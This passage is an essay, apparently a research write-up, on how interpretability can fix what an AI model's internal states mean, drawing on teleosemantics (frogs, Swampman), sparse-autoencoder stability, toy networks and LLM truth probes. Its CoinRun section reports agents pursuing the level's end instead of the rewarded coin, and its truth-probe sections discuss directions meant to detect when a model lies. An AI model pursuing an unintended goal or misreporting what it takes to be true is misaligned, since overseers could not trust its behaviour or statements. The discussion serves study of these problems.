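Some dictionary features appear in one training run and not in the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model, Llama 3 8B, with different random seeds, and the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about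 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none.

The unstable features had less effect on the model. They were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic labels for unstable features also tended to describe spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

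However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided it up differently, so they are not just noise. For example, in three dimensions, an entry that points equally between another dictionary's three perpendicular entries has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it matches none of them, even though both dictionaries cover the whole space. In such cases, the network may well use something in the region, but no single entry is a good candidate for the vehicle. In GPT-2, the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's, so finding the region narrows the search only a little.

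The number of features that recur also depends on the researcher's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a small model with three random seeds. When 64 entries could be active at once, 64% of features recurred in all three runs, but when 256 could be active, only 3% did. The features that recurred seem to be the same across runs, since matching pairs were active on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

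Good scores on other measures do not guarantee that features recur. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports stability scores above 98 out of 100, but these measure how distinguishable the entries of a single dictionary are, not whether a second run would find them again.

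If the "horse" feature appears in only one training run of the autoencoder, its response to the cow is poor evidence that the network made a mistake. We can be more confident in the vehicle if the feature recurs, but all the runs share the same training objective, so they can share its biases. For example, the penalty that makes a "horse" entry inactive for ponies pushes every run in the same direction. Comparing the autoencoder with a probe or an edit is therefore a more independent check than training it again.

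### Flies and pellets

Some disputes about content would remain even if measurement were perfect. The signal that makes a frog snap at flies also makes it snap at pellets an experimenter throws, and philosophers disagree about whether the frog is then making a mistake.

On Millikan's theory, a frog's visual signal is false when an inedible pellet triggers it. The frog's prey-catching system uses the signal, and that system's function is to provide food. In the past, the system succeeded when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means "frog food".

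On Neander's theory, the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", because no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value as such. The signal is therefore accurate when the pellet triggers it. Neander still allows for errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Fodor used the frog as an objection to both kinds of theory. Suppose that the flies in the frog's pond are the only small, dark, moving things there, and that they all fit that description. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function either way, and if the content depends on our description, the theory has not explained it. Fodor's own theory of asymmetric dependence seems to favour "small, dark, moving thing", because flies trigger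 the signal only by looking like that, and a frog could lose its sensitivity to some other feature of flies and still snap at pellets.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes Fodor's objection from a second one, which would remain even if many small dark things were not flies. Selection favoured the whole sequence in which the frog detects something small and dark, catches it, digests it and survives. Each step helps to explain why frogs have the detector. Millikan and Neander choose different steps to determine what the detector represents, and each needs a reason for the choice beyond the fact that selection occurred.

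Neander argues that her contents fit the science of vision, in which animals first represent the visible surfaces of things and only later, if at all, what those surfaces indicate. Millikan's choice of content explains why snapping is worth the effort. But one objection is that a diseased fly is no good to a frog, so the signal ought to mean "uninfected food", or even "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the visual system would have to be sensitive to signs of infection before it could have the function of reporting infection. This restriction is sensible, though it brings her theory closer to Neander's.

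### Two cues that never disagree

A very small network shows how training can leave content open. In each example there are two cues, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a target, $y$. All three are 1 or all three are 0. The output is $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$. When the cues are present, each weight receives the same push,

$$1 - w_1 - w_2.$$

If both weights start at zero, they rise together until they add up to 1, so each ends at $1/2$. Because every example supported both connections equally, nothing in this history makes the output a response to one cue rather than the other.

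If we then retrain the network on examples in which only one cue is present and the target follows cue 1, $w_1$ moves to 1 and $w_2$ moves to 0. This is because examples with cue 1 change $w_1$ in proportion to $1-w_1$, and examples with cue 2 change $w_2$ in proportion to $-w_2$.

| Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Output after the original training | After retraining on cue 1 | After retraining on cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
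| Present | Present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Absent | Present | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining gave the output a more definite content than it had before, rather than revealing what it had represented all along. The last column shows that if the new targets had followed cue 2, the same network would have gone to the opposite extreme just as quickly.

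Real networks are rarely so symmetrical. If $w_1$ starts at 0.2 and $w_2$ at 0, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, because training changes both weights by the same amount. The network then relies more on cue 1, but only because of its random starting point, and a selectionist has no reason to treat that as a difference in function.

Cues can also differ in strength. Suppose that cue 1 takes the value 2 when it is present and cue 2 still takes the value 1. Training from zero now gives weights of $2/5$ and $1/5$, so cue 1 contributes $4/5$ of the output and cue 2 contributes $1/5$. Both cues predicted the target perfectly, but cue 1 was easier to learn from. Here a follower of Neander can reasonably say that training mostly selected a response to cue 1, because most of the reduction in loss came through that connection. We can discover this by showing the trained network one cue at a time, but we should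 do so before retraining it, because retraining would erase the evidence.

### The coin at the end of the level

Something similar happened in the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents that started on the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

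Some agents skilfully reached the end without the coin, so they had not simply become incompetent. The researchers counted these cases separately from those in which an agent died or got stuck. They also found that the more often the coin was placed randomly during training, the less likely agents were to run to the end without it.

Later work confirmed the result and also showed that it is easy to misread. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated it and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where it was somewhere else. This is weak evidence that the agent was looking for coins, because an agent running through a level will often bump into the coin on the way, and a baseline agent got it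 in 55.50%. The small remaining difference may reflect only that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The coin and the end of the level were not quite like the two cues, because the game rewarded the agent for getting the coin, and the end was just where the coin happened to be. The agent resembles the frog in this respect. It was rewarded for finding the coin, as frogs benefited from nutrition, but it mainly responded to something else. Suppose that some state inside the agent keeps it heading right. On Papineau's theory, the state plausibly represents that there is a coin ahead, because heading right earned the reward when there was one. The state is then false once the agent has run past the coin. On Neander's theory, the state represents whatever the agent had become sensitive to, such as the layout of the level, and it may be accurate.

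Success rates don't show which of these readings is correct. They also don show whether the agent fails to detect a coin in the middle of the level, or detects it but doesn't use the information. A probe for the coin's position, followed by an edit, could answer that question about the vehicle, but the result would not establish which theory of content to accept.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

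The same ambiguity affects one of the more practical projects in interpretability, the search for a direction that shows whether a language model takes a statement to be true. Researchers could use such a direction to detect lies. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small networks to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, with impressive accuracy even on new topics.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of the probes' accuracy over three late layers.

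| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" entirely would have classified roughly 18% of the negated facts correctly, so these probes apparently ignored it in part. The extra training helped only a little, even though it included the original version of every negated test statement, along with negated statements on the other topic.

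Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that Burns and colleagues (2022) had developed to avoid labels altogether. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss for the pair is

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

which is low when the two add up to 1 and one of them is near zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, they gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Logical consistency was never going to single out truth, because other properties are consistent in the same way. For instance, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is not both, also add up to 1.

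Marks and Tegmark (2023) were more successful in *The Geometry of Truth*. They suggested that a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" might pick up how closely two words are associated rather than truth. "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated in the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France", so training on statements together with their negations should cancel out the association and leave truth. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained this way generalised better. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

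These results also count against the idea that the probes detect likely text. LLaMA-2-70B tends to assign higher probability to true statements about cities than to false ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and probability. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because France is the country most likely to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at identifying true statements where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

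Marks and Tegmark's interventions are harder to interpret. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, then added the resulting direction to the activations for a false statement. A score of 0 means that the intervention had no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident in the false statement as in a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 even though it was a poor guide to truth, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. They tested the interventions on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so a direction for either might have worked. Their evidence that the model distinguishes truth from probability therefore comes from the probes, not the interventions.

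### Why the probes disagreed

Part of the disagreement was about which layer to test. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on similar facts. Up to layer 10, however, when given negated statements, it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe was accurate on both simple and negated statements. The early layers seem to hold something like word association, and a direction for truth emerges only later. A researcher who tested a single layer on simple facts could not have told which of these the probe had found.

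Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead attributes their result to the model they used, because it found consistent directions for statements and their negations only in more capable models. On either explanation, the probes read a vehicle with a content other than truth, so the negation failures don't show that no truth direction exists.

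Poulis and colleagues found that, even in good layers, probes for simple facts transferred poorly to statements that the model could check only by counting or by several steps of arithmetic. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes for five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. Some directions worked for every kind and others for only one, and the specialised directions were more effective for steering. This looks like feature splitting again, with a general content and several narrower ones in the same model.

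The results also depend on the method used to find a direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that probes that can answer only "true" or "false" pick up directions that partly reflect other properties, and it adds the answer "neither". Steering along its direction for "true" scored 0.439 on a scale like Marks and Tegmark's, compared with 0.155 for a difference of averages. The difference of averages had been the most effective method in most of Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

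### True, widely believed or accepted here

Even if the direction does not stand for likely text, it may stand for something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list possibilities such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can't easily rule these out, because they need statements they can label with confidence, and those tend to be ones nearly everyone agrees on. Truth and consensus are then like the two cues. Negation doesn't separate them, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is both true and generally believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge they could not distinguish truth from common belief.

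A popular myth, such as the claim that we use only ten per cent of our brains, would distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for common belief. If the model has the information to recognise the myth, only the truth direction should classify it as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a historical version of this test, with false statements that people in some past era believed. The direction that separated these from statements false in that era was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so a model can encode what an era believed separately from whatever the truth probe detects. This is some evidence that the probe does not detect what is widely believed, but it concerns past beliefs, and today's consensus coincides with truth in the statements used to train the probe. The researchers also warn that the probe may track coherence or likelihood.

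Other findings suggest that the content may be closer to "accepted in this text". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that shifting a premise along such a direction also shifted the conclusion, as we would expect if the model uses the direction in reasoning. But context irrelevant to a statement's truth often shifted the statement too. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The change mainly affects statements relevant to the conversation, and general knowledge stays much the same.

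If the direction represents truth, such a reversal is an error caused by the conversation, but if it represents what the current text accepts, the reversal may be correct. We can't tell which by examining the direction alone, so it would help to see what else changes. In the same conversation, we could ask the model to write a plain encyclopedia entry on the subject, or to plan something that will fail if the statement is false. If the reversal carries over into these tasks, the model is treating the statement as false and not just going along with the conversation.

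Training history is another clue. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements occurred with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. This lowered its loss on later tokens, because if the first statement in a passage is false, the rest is probably unreliable too.

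On a selectionist account, the direction's content might be "this passage is accurate", because the direction was useful for predicting whether the *next* statement would be true. In the toy model, this hardly differs from "this statement is true", since the researchers kept truths and falsehoods in separate passages. On the internet, popular myths often appear among accurate statements. A model that treated the ten per cent myth as a sign of unreliable text would then make worse predictions, and training would favour a direction closer to "the sort of thing that generally accurate texts assert". Researchers could check whether, and how often, the training data mixes myths with accurate statements in this way.

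### What to do when training has not separated the candidates

One option is to accept that the content is indeterminate. Dennett thinks this is harmless in the frog's case, and Papineau once held that creatures without beliefs and desires have no determinate contents. Bergman (2021) compares the frog's signal to a vague word. There may be no exact point at which someone becomes bald, but many people clearly are or aren't. Similarly, the frog's signal definitely isn't about the weather, even if nothing determines whether it means "fly" or "food". Bergman adds that such indeterminacy would explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog.

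The content of the network with two equal weights does seem indeterminate, since every relevant fact is symmetrical. Indeterminacy is a more serious problem for a truth direction. Even if no fact settles whether the direction represents "true" or "widely believed", it is still a good guide to where Paris is. But people would most want a lie detector for questions on which the majority may be wrong, and on those questions the direction's reading would have no settled meaning.

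We can also test inputs on which the candidates differ, as the CoinRun researchers did when they moved the coin. Such tests are easy to run, and they can rule out a proposed vehicle or show which property the network responds to. But they settle the content only if we already accept a theory like Neander's, on which sensitivity determines content. Millikan, for example, knows that frogs snap at pellets and concludes that the frogs are often wrong. Some test inputs are also so unlike anything in training that the response may be an accident. The two-cue network outputs $1/2$ when it receives a single cue, but nothing in training favoured or discouraged that answer.

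Some philosophers prefer whichever candidate is the more natural property. Martínez (2013) argues that the frog's signal refers to the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, mobile and nutritious so often go together, which would make the content something like "fly". This works well for the horse feature, because being a horse explains why a certain outline, a mane and hooves occur together, while being either a horse or a cow at night does not. "True" also looks more natural than "believed by most Westerners". But naturalness does not help with the coin, since a coin is no more natural than a wall. We also cannot assume that networks learn natural properties first, since the network with unequal cues relied on whichever cue had the larger numbers.

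The remaining option is to fix the content by how a consumer uses the output, but this works only if the consumer's own success has depended on the difference between the candidate contents. If the two-cue network passes its output to a later unit that acts only when it receives at least 0.75, the unit acts only when both cues are present. If the threshold is 0.25, either cue is enough. We might then say that the output represents "both" in the first case and "either" in the second. But if the later unit learned from the same examples, it received only outputs of 0 and 1 during training, so training did not favour one threshold over the other.

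A state is more likely to have more than one content in a large model, where many components read it. Suppose one component uses the truth direction to predict how a careless author will continue, which depends on what the author accepts, and another uses it to work out an answer that raters will check against the facts. If training improved both components, we have reason to look for two contents, perhaps carried by slightly different directions. If only the first component exists, "accepted in this text" is a better label than "true", however accurately the probe classifies statements about capital cities.

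## Whether content depends on a network's history

If a state gets its content from selection, its content depends on past events. Many people find this hard to accept, because what a brain does next depends only on its present condition and surroundings. The same is true of a network whose weights no longer change.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure chance, forms a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. This Swampman goes home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. Davidson raised the case as a difficulty for his own theory of content, which was historical but did not involve functions. Against teleosemantics, the argument runs as follows:

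1. When Swampman forms, he is physically identical to Davidson, but he has no history of evolution, learning or design.
2. On a historical theory, a state has content only if it has the right kind of history.
3. So on such a theory, none of Swampman's states has content.
4. But some of Swampman's states do have content.
5. So the theory is false.

The fourth premise is more plausible for some thoughts than for others. Swampman has never come across coffee, so it is a little odd to say that he is thinking about it when he asks for some. Ramana, Steve and John suggest a better example in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. If Swampman says that the swamp smells terrible, he seems to be thinking about the swamp and its smell. A historical theory allows that the same chemistry occurs in his brain as in Davidson's, but implies that this thought is neither true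 nor false.

Millikan and Neander reject the fourth premise. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, even though this is impossible because water is H₂O. If content has a historical nature, our intuition about Swampman may be wrong in the same way. On a common view, whether an animal is a tiger likewise depends on its ancestry, so a chance duplicate of a tiger is not a tiger. Shea thinks this reply is incomplete because other properties, such as weight, don't depend on history. Swampman would fall off a cliff just as we would, so we need a reason to think that content is like species membership rather than weight.

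Papineau used to give the same reply. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he explains that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed his mind by asking whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. If they have no beliefs or plans, they seem to be in the same position as cows, but killing them for meat would clearly be wrong. Papineau now allows that Swampman might have beliefs, but argues that this does not matter. We pick out beliefs by the role they play in people's lives, and teleosemantics is a claim about which states play that role in the actual world. Similarly, we can imagine a liquid that is just like water but is not H₂O, and this is no objection to the chemical claim that water is H₂O. On this reading, the second premise applies only to actual thinkers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte objects that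 a theory that reduces content to selection history cannot allow even a possible thinker with no such history.

Papineau's reply works only if Swampman remains imaginary. He says that actual cases would be a real threat. We could perhaps dismiss a few, as chemists can dismiss rare molecules of heavy water, but if there were many Swamppeople, teleosemantics would be wrong about what beliefs are. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that a version of the Swampman objection needs only real organisms.

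Shea accepts that a newly formed duplicate of the simple, unconscious systems his theory covers would have no contents. He imagines two such systems, Catcher, which reliably catches moving objects, and Misser, which reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If an accident turned Catcher into Misser, it might be failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one, and we couldn't tell which from its present condition alone. Content is supposed to explain success and failure, so at this stage it has nothing to explain. Once feedback begins to reinforce catching, missing becomes a failure. On Shea's view, a newly formed duplicate would therefore need only a short period of learning to acquire contents, not a long evolutionary past. He leaves open whether a duplicate of a whole person would have conscious thoughts from the start.

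Swampman may be appealing as a counterexample largely because we believe he would be conscious. If a tomato looks red to him, it seems to follow that he represents it as red. We can test the role of history without this complication by considering a file of weights instead.

### Identical weights

Take again the feature that fires for horses and for cows at night, and the single weight $w$ that connects it to an output. In file A, the weight comes from training on 100 horses with a target of 1 and 20 cows at night with a target of 0. In file B, it comes from training on 100 cows at night with a target of 1 and 20 horses with a target of 0. If both weights start at zero and each step uses all the images, the total push is the same in both runs:

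$$100(1-w) - 20w = 100 - 120w.$$

Both weights therefore pass through the same values and end at 5/6. File C contains the same number, but a random number generator produced it.

| File | Images that supported the connection | Output of 5/6 for a cow at night |
|---|---|---|
| A | Horses | A mistake |
| B | Cows at night | Correct |
| C | None | Neither |

The last column shows what a consumer theory implies if we treat a high output as a report rather than as an estimate of probability. Not every historical theory distinguishes A from B. If the earlier layers respond only to a horse-like outline, a theory like Neander's might assign that outline as the content in both cases. File C would still have no content, because nothing has selected its connection. Goldstein and Levinstein would presumably agree about C, since they hold that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in lowering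 the loss during training.

A researcher who has only the files cannot tell them apart. Let $\theta$ stand for a file's weights and let $T$ be any test of the network on inputs $x$, such as a probe, an ablation or a patching experiment. If the weights are the same, then

$$\theta_A = \theta_B \quad \Rightarrow \quad T(\theta_A, x) = T(\theta_B, x).$$

If the contents of A and B differ, no procedure that uses only the weights and activations can correctly identify what both represent, however many tests we run.

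The files also raise problems for two replies to Swampman. In Shea's reply, the duplicate acquires contents by learning, but file C never learns if its weights stay fixed. Someone could start using it as a horse detector, but its task would then come from that person's intentions. Papineau's reply requires chance duplicates to be imaginary, but C would be easy to make. If the weight has 16 bits and every pattern of bits is equally likely, the generator will produce the right one about once in 65,536 attempts. Papineau could reply that a single weight does nothing like what a belief does. For a network with 1,000 such weights, the chance is one in $2^{16{,}000}$, so nobody will produce a large language model this way.

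Files A and B raise no such problem for Papineau, since both have ordinary training histories. But a historical theory does imply that one network makes a mistake when the other does not, even though the two will always behave identically. This is strange if we expect content to help us predict outputs, but less strange if we want to know whether an output was the kind of success that explains why the connection exists, because that explanation differs between the two files.

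### Weights as evidence and training records

Weights can still be good evidence of history. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \theta)}{P(B \mid \theta)} = \frac{P(\theta \mid A)}{P(\theta \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If half the files in a folder came from A's training and half from the random generator, a file with a weight of 5/6 would be 65,536 times as likely to have come from A's training. But the weight can't help us choose between A and B, because both were equally certain to produce it. We might still think A more likely because people more often want to detect horses, but we would then be relying on what we know about people rather than on the weight.

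Larger networks often retain more traces of their earlier training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of networks that had different early training but the same final training data. In most of the 20 main experiments, the two networks came to behave alike while their internal representations remained different. In one test, the difference remained after 50,000 further updates. It shrank when the networks used LeakyReLU units, which pass on a small signal where ordinary ReLU units output zero. This suggests that part of the effect comes from units that had become hard to retrain. A researcher might therefore learn something about a network's early training from its activations even when its outputs reveal nothing about it. However, a trace of an earlier stage does not show what that stage rewarded, and A and B contain no trace that distinguishes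 them.

On a historical theory, training records are part of the evidence about content. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, on such a theory, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the model's disposition to produce it. We therefore need to know how the model was trained on text and on any later feedback. Saved copies of the weights are not enough to establish this, since A and B had the same weights at every step although their training used different mixes of images and opposite labels. If a company publishes a model's weights but not its training data or scoring rules, outsiders can find out what its states do but may be unable to find out which of those effects training favoured.

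### Copied, merged, distilled and compiled networks

If a company copies file A to a second server because A detects horses, the copied connection inherits that function on Millikan's theory. Copying C passes on no function at first. But someone might generate thousands of random files, test them on pictures of horses and keep C because it does well. This search is a form of selection, though it acts on the whole file, and a different historical theory might not count a single choice as selection. We therefore can't tell whether C got its weight by luck without knowing how someone came to keep it.

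Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. If we merge A and B, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{5}{6}\right) = \tfrac{5}{6},$$

which is the same file again. Half of its value comes from a history that favoured horses and penalised cows at night, and half from a history that did the reverse. We might be tempted to say that its content is "horse or cow at night", but neither history favoured responding to both. A selectionist would do better to say that the content is indeterminate until further training or use favours one candidate.

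Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If A is the teacher, the student's target is 5/6 for every horse and every cow at night. The total push on its weight is $120(5/6 - w)$, which again equals $100 - 120w$. The student passes through the same weights as A, but each cow supports the connection as much as each horse does. The student is right to give 5/6 for a cow by the standard of its own training, because the teacher would do the same, but it has copied a mistake by the standard of the teacher's training. Proponents of a historical theory therefore have to say whether the student's contents come from the feedback it received or from the network it imitated. The answer matters most where the teacher is wrong, since the two standards agree elsewhere.

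Engineers can also compile a program into a network by calculating weights that carry out its steps. The programmer may know exactly which variable each direction stands for, which no one knows for most trained models. But these contents come from the programmer's intentions, not from selection. If someone then fine-tunes the network, some directions may also acquire functions from training, and the program's documentation will gradually become a less reliable guide to those directions.

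### Structural optimisation

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) starts from the idea that something means what it has been optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is *historically optimised* if an optimiser, such as a person or natural selection, helped to produce it. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict its features well by supposing that it was optimised, whether or not it was. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start.

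If structure determines content, coincidences can have meaning. There is so much gas in the universe that, somewhere, its particles will briefly spell "1+1=2". The idea that gas carries messages predicts gas in general very badly, but it fits that patch at that moment perfectly, so the patch has a meaning if we judge each thing separately. If history determines content, the patch means nothing, and neither do Swampman's thoughts when he first appears. Demski treats this as a choice between the two views, not a refutation of either. He also points out that Swampman would soon start improving his thoughts by checking them against his surroundings, while the message in the gas would disperse.

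A commenter on Demski's post proposes that a state has content if it has the right role between a mechanism that produces it and one that uses it, even if neither has been selected. This would include Swampman, who has both mechanisms, but exclude the gas, which has neither. But many mechanisms can use the same state, and the commenter acknowledges that without history it may be hard to say which of them determines its content.

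Ramana and colleagues suggest a more exact test of structure. Suppose that the shortest program that generates an object has the form

$$\arg\max_x\ \text{objective}(x) \quad \text{subject to constraints}(x),$$

and that it is much shorter than any program of another form. The object is then well modelled as optimised for that objective. For example, we could describe the weights of a network that plays Go by giving its architecture, its training objective and some leftover randomness, instead of listing every weight. If driftwood happens to wash up in a pile whose pieces fit together into a sphere, the pile passes the test too.

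Files A, B and C contain the same number, so this test must give the same result for all three. A single number leaves almost nothing to compress, so perhaps none of them counts as optimised. Even if we add both training sets to our background knowledge, we can describe the weight as the best fit to A's set or to B's, and the two descriptions are equally long. Structure therefore gives us no reason to prefer "horse" to "cow at night".

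Error is possible on this view because optimisation is rarely perfect. A description such as "fires for horses, with these few exceptions" can be shorter than one with a more complicated objective, and the exceptions then count as mistakes. But if exceptions are frequent, "horse or cow at night" may give the shorter description. Whether a response is a mistake would then again depend partly on how often it occurs, which teleosemantics was meant to avoid.

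In the abstract of a talk, Cao proposes a middle course on which the forces responsible for selection matter, rather than its history. These forces push a system towards being one way and away from others. Training on A's images exerts such a force. If we raise the weight to 0.9, the total push becomes −8, and if we lower it to 0.8, the push becomes +4, so either way the weight returns to 5/6. The same training would hold file C in place just as firmly. This account explains error in terms of what the force opposes, but the force stops acting on a network when training ends, so on a strict reading file A would lose its function by the day its developers released it.

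### Present goals

Other theories tie functions to what a part does for an organism now. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, defines a biological function as a stable contribution to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Swampman's heart can have the function of pumping because pumping keeps him alive. A damaged heart also has this function, because other hearts of the same type can pump.

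On this account, an animal can discover its own mistakes. Suppose it sees a horse on a dark night and activates the state it normally uses for cows. It then expects the shape to moo and to look more like a cow at closer range. If a different state available to the animal would make better predictions, the first state misrepresents the horse, and a properly working brain will switch to the second. Nobody has to identify a special period of learning that permanently fixed the content.

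History still has a role in this account, because Piccinini thinks that states acquire their content through active learning, in which an animal moves, observes the results and adjusts. Swampman's heart may have a function immediately, but it is less clear that his thoughts have content before he has learned anything. The account is also hard for artificial networks to satisfy. Piccinini argues that typical networks do not act through a body in real time and lack the internal signals that animals use to evaluate their own condition. This applies to file A as much as to file C. Either could have a function as a tool that contributes to its user's goals, but this function would change with the user.

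### Future corrections and future selection

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases a state's content on what further learning would lead it to indicate. Suppose a state currently responds to a set of features $F$ in an environment $E$. Its forward-looking content is the property $F^+$ that it is systematically likely to indicate better in $E$ if properly functioning error correction revises it. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". On this theory, her concept already meant *cat*, because children who make this mistake reliably learn to tell cats from tigers. Her response to the tiger was an error because further learning would tend to eliminate it.

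Buckner argues that the brain can detect such errors without knowing the future, because it only has to compare its expectations with what it observes next. For example, someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and its silence is evidence of a mistake even if nobody has told them what their concept will come to represent. The theory also explains why we might judge a frog differently from a child. If a frog will never learn to stop snapping at pellets, it isn't correcting its error, and its signal lacks forward-looking content. Buckner allows that the signal could still have a simpler kind of content.

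Suppose a network is learning to predict video. When it is shown a cow at night, its horse feature fires and it predicts a mane, but the next frame is brighter and shows no mane. On this view, the feature's content is "horse" if learning from such errors reliably makes it better at detecting horses. Two copies with identical weights have the same forward-looking content if they keep learning in the same way from the same environment, even if one was trained and the other formed by chance. But if we move one copy to a place with many cows and no horses, learning may change what its feature detects. The weights alone therefore still don't settle the content, which also depends on the environment and the learning rule.

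This drawback is greatest for models whose weights no longer change. Like the frog, such a model may repeat the same error forever. It can sometimes correct itself within a conversation, and Buckner's theory might apply to the states involved, but the correction usually does not carry over to the next conversation. Buckner's definition also requires error correction to be *properly functioning*. If a history of selection determines what counts as proper functioning, the theory still depends on history.

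A bolder proposal is that future selection fixes function directly. Bigelow and Pargetter suggested in 1987 that a trait's functions are the effects that give an organism a propensity to succeed under natural selection. Applied to a network, this would mean that a connection's function is whatever effect later training will preserve, and that its output is a mistake if it lacks that effect. Suppose developers are about to retrain file A to detect all large animals. Today's output of 5/6 for a cow is already closer to correct than an output of zero, although everything in A's past training counted against it. If the developers cancel the plan tonight, the same output becomes a mistake again or, if they never train the network further, neither right nor wrong.

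We could avoid this by asking what selection *would* preserve rather than what it will preserve. But for almost any effect, some possible training run would preserve it, so the connection would have far too many functions. Shea makes this objection to forward-looking theories in general, and adds that a future benefit cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now. For example, the retraining that might explain why $w$ is close to 1 next week cannot explain why it is 5/6 today.

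## Whether language models represent the world or only text

If a state's content depends on what training selected it for, a language model's states might represent only text, because during pre-training the model receives only text and the loss compares its predictions only with more text. For example, a state that is active when a passage discusses horses might have the function of tracking the word "horse" and the words that tend to accompany it, not the animals.

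This affects what counts as an error. A model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting its text well, for instance if the text is a flat-earth pamphlet. One of its states may accurately represent that the *author* thinks the earth is flat. Another may even represent the earth as round, while later layers adjust the output to suit the pamphlet. The model contains an error only if some state represents the earth itself as flat, and the false sentence is little evidence of that.

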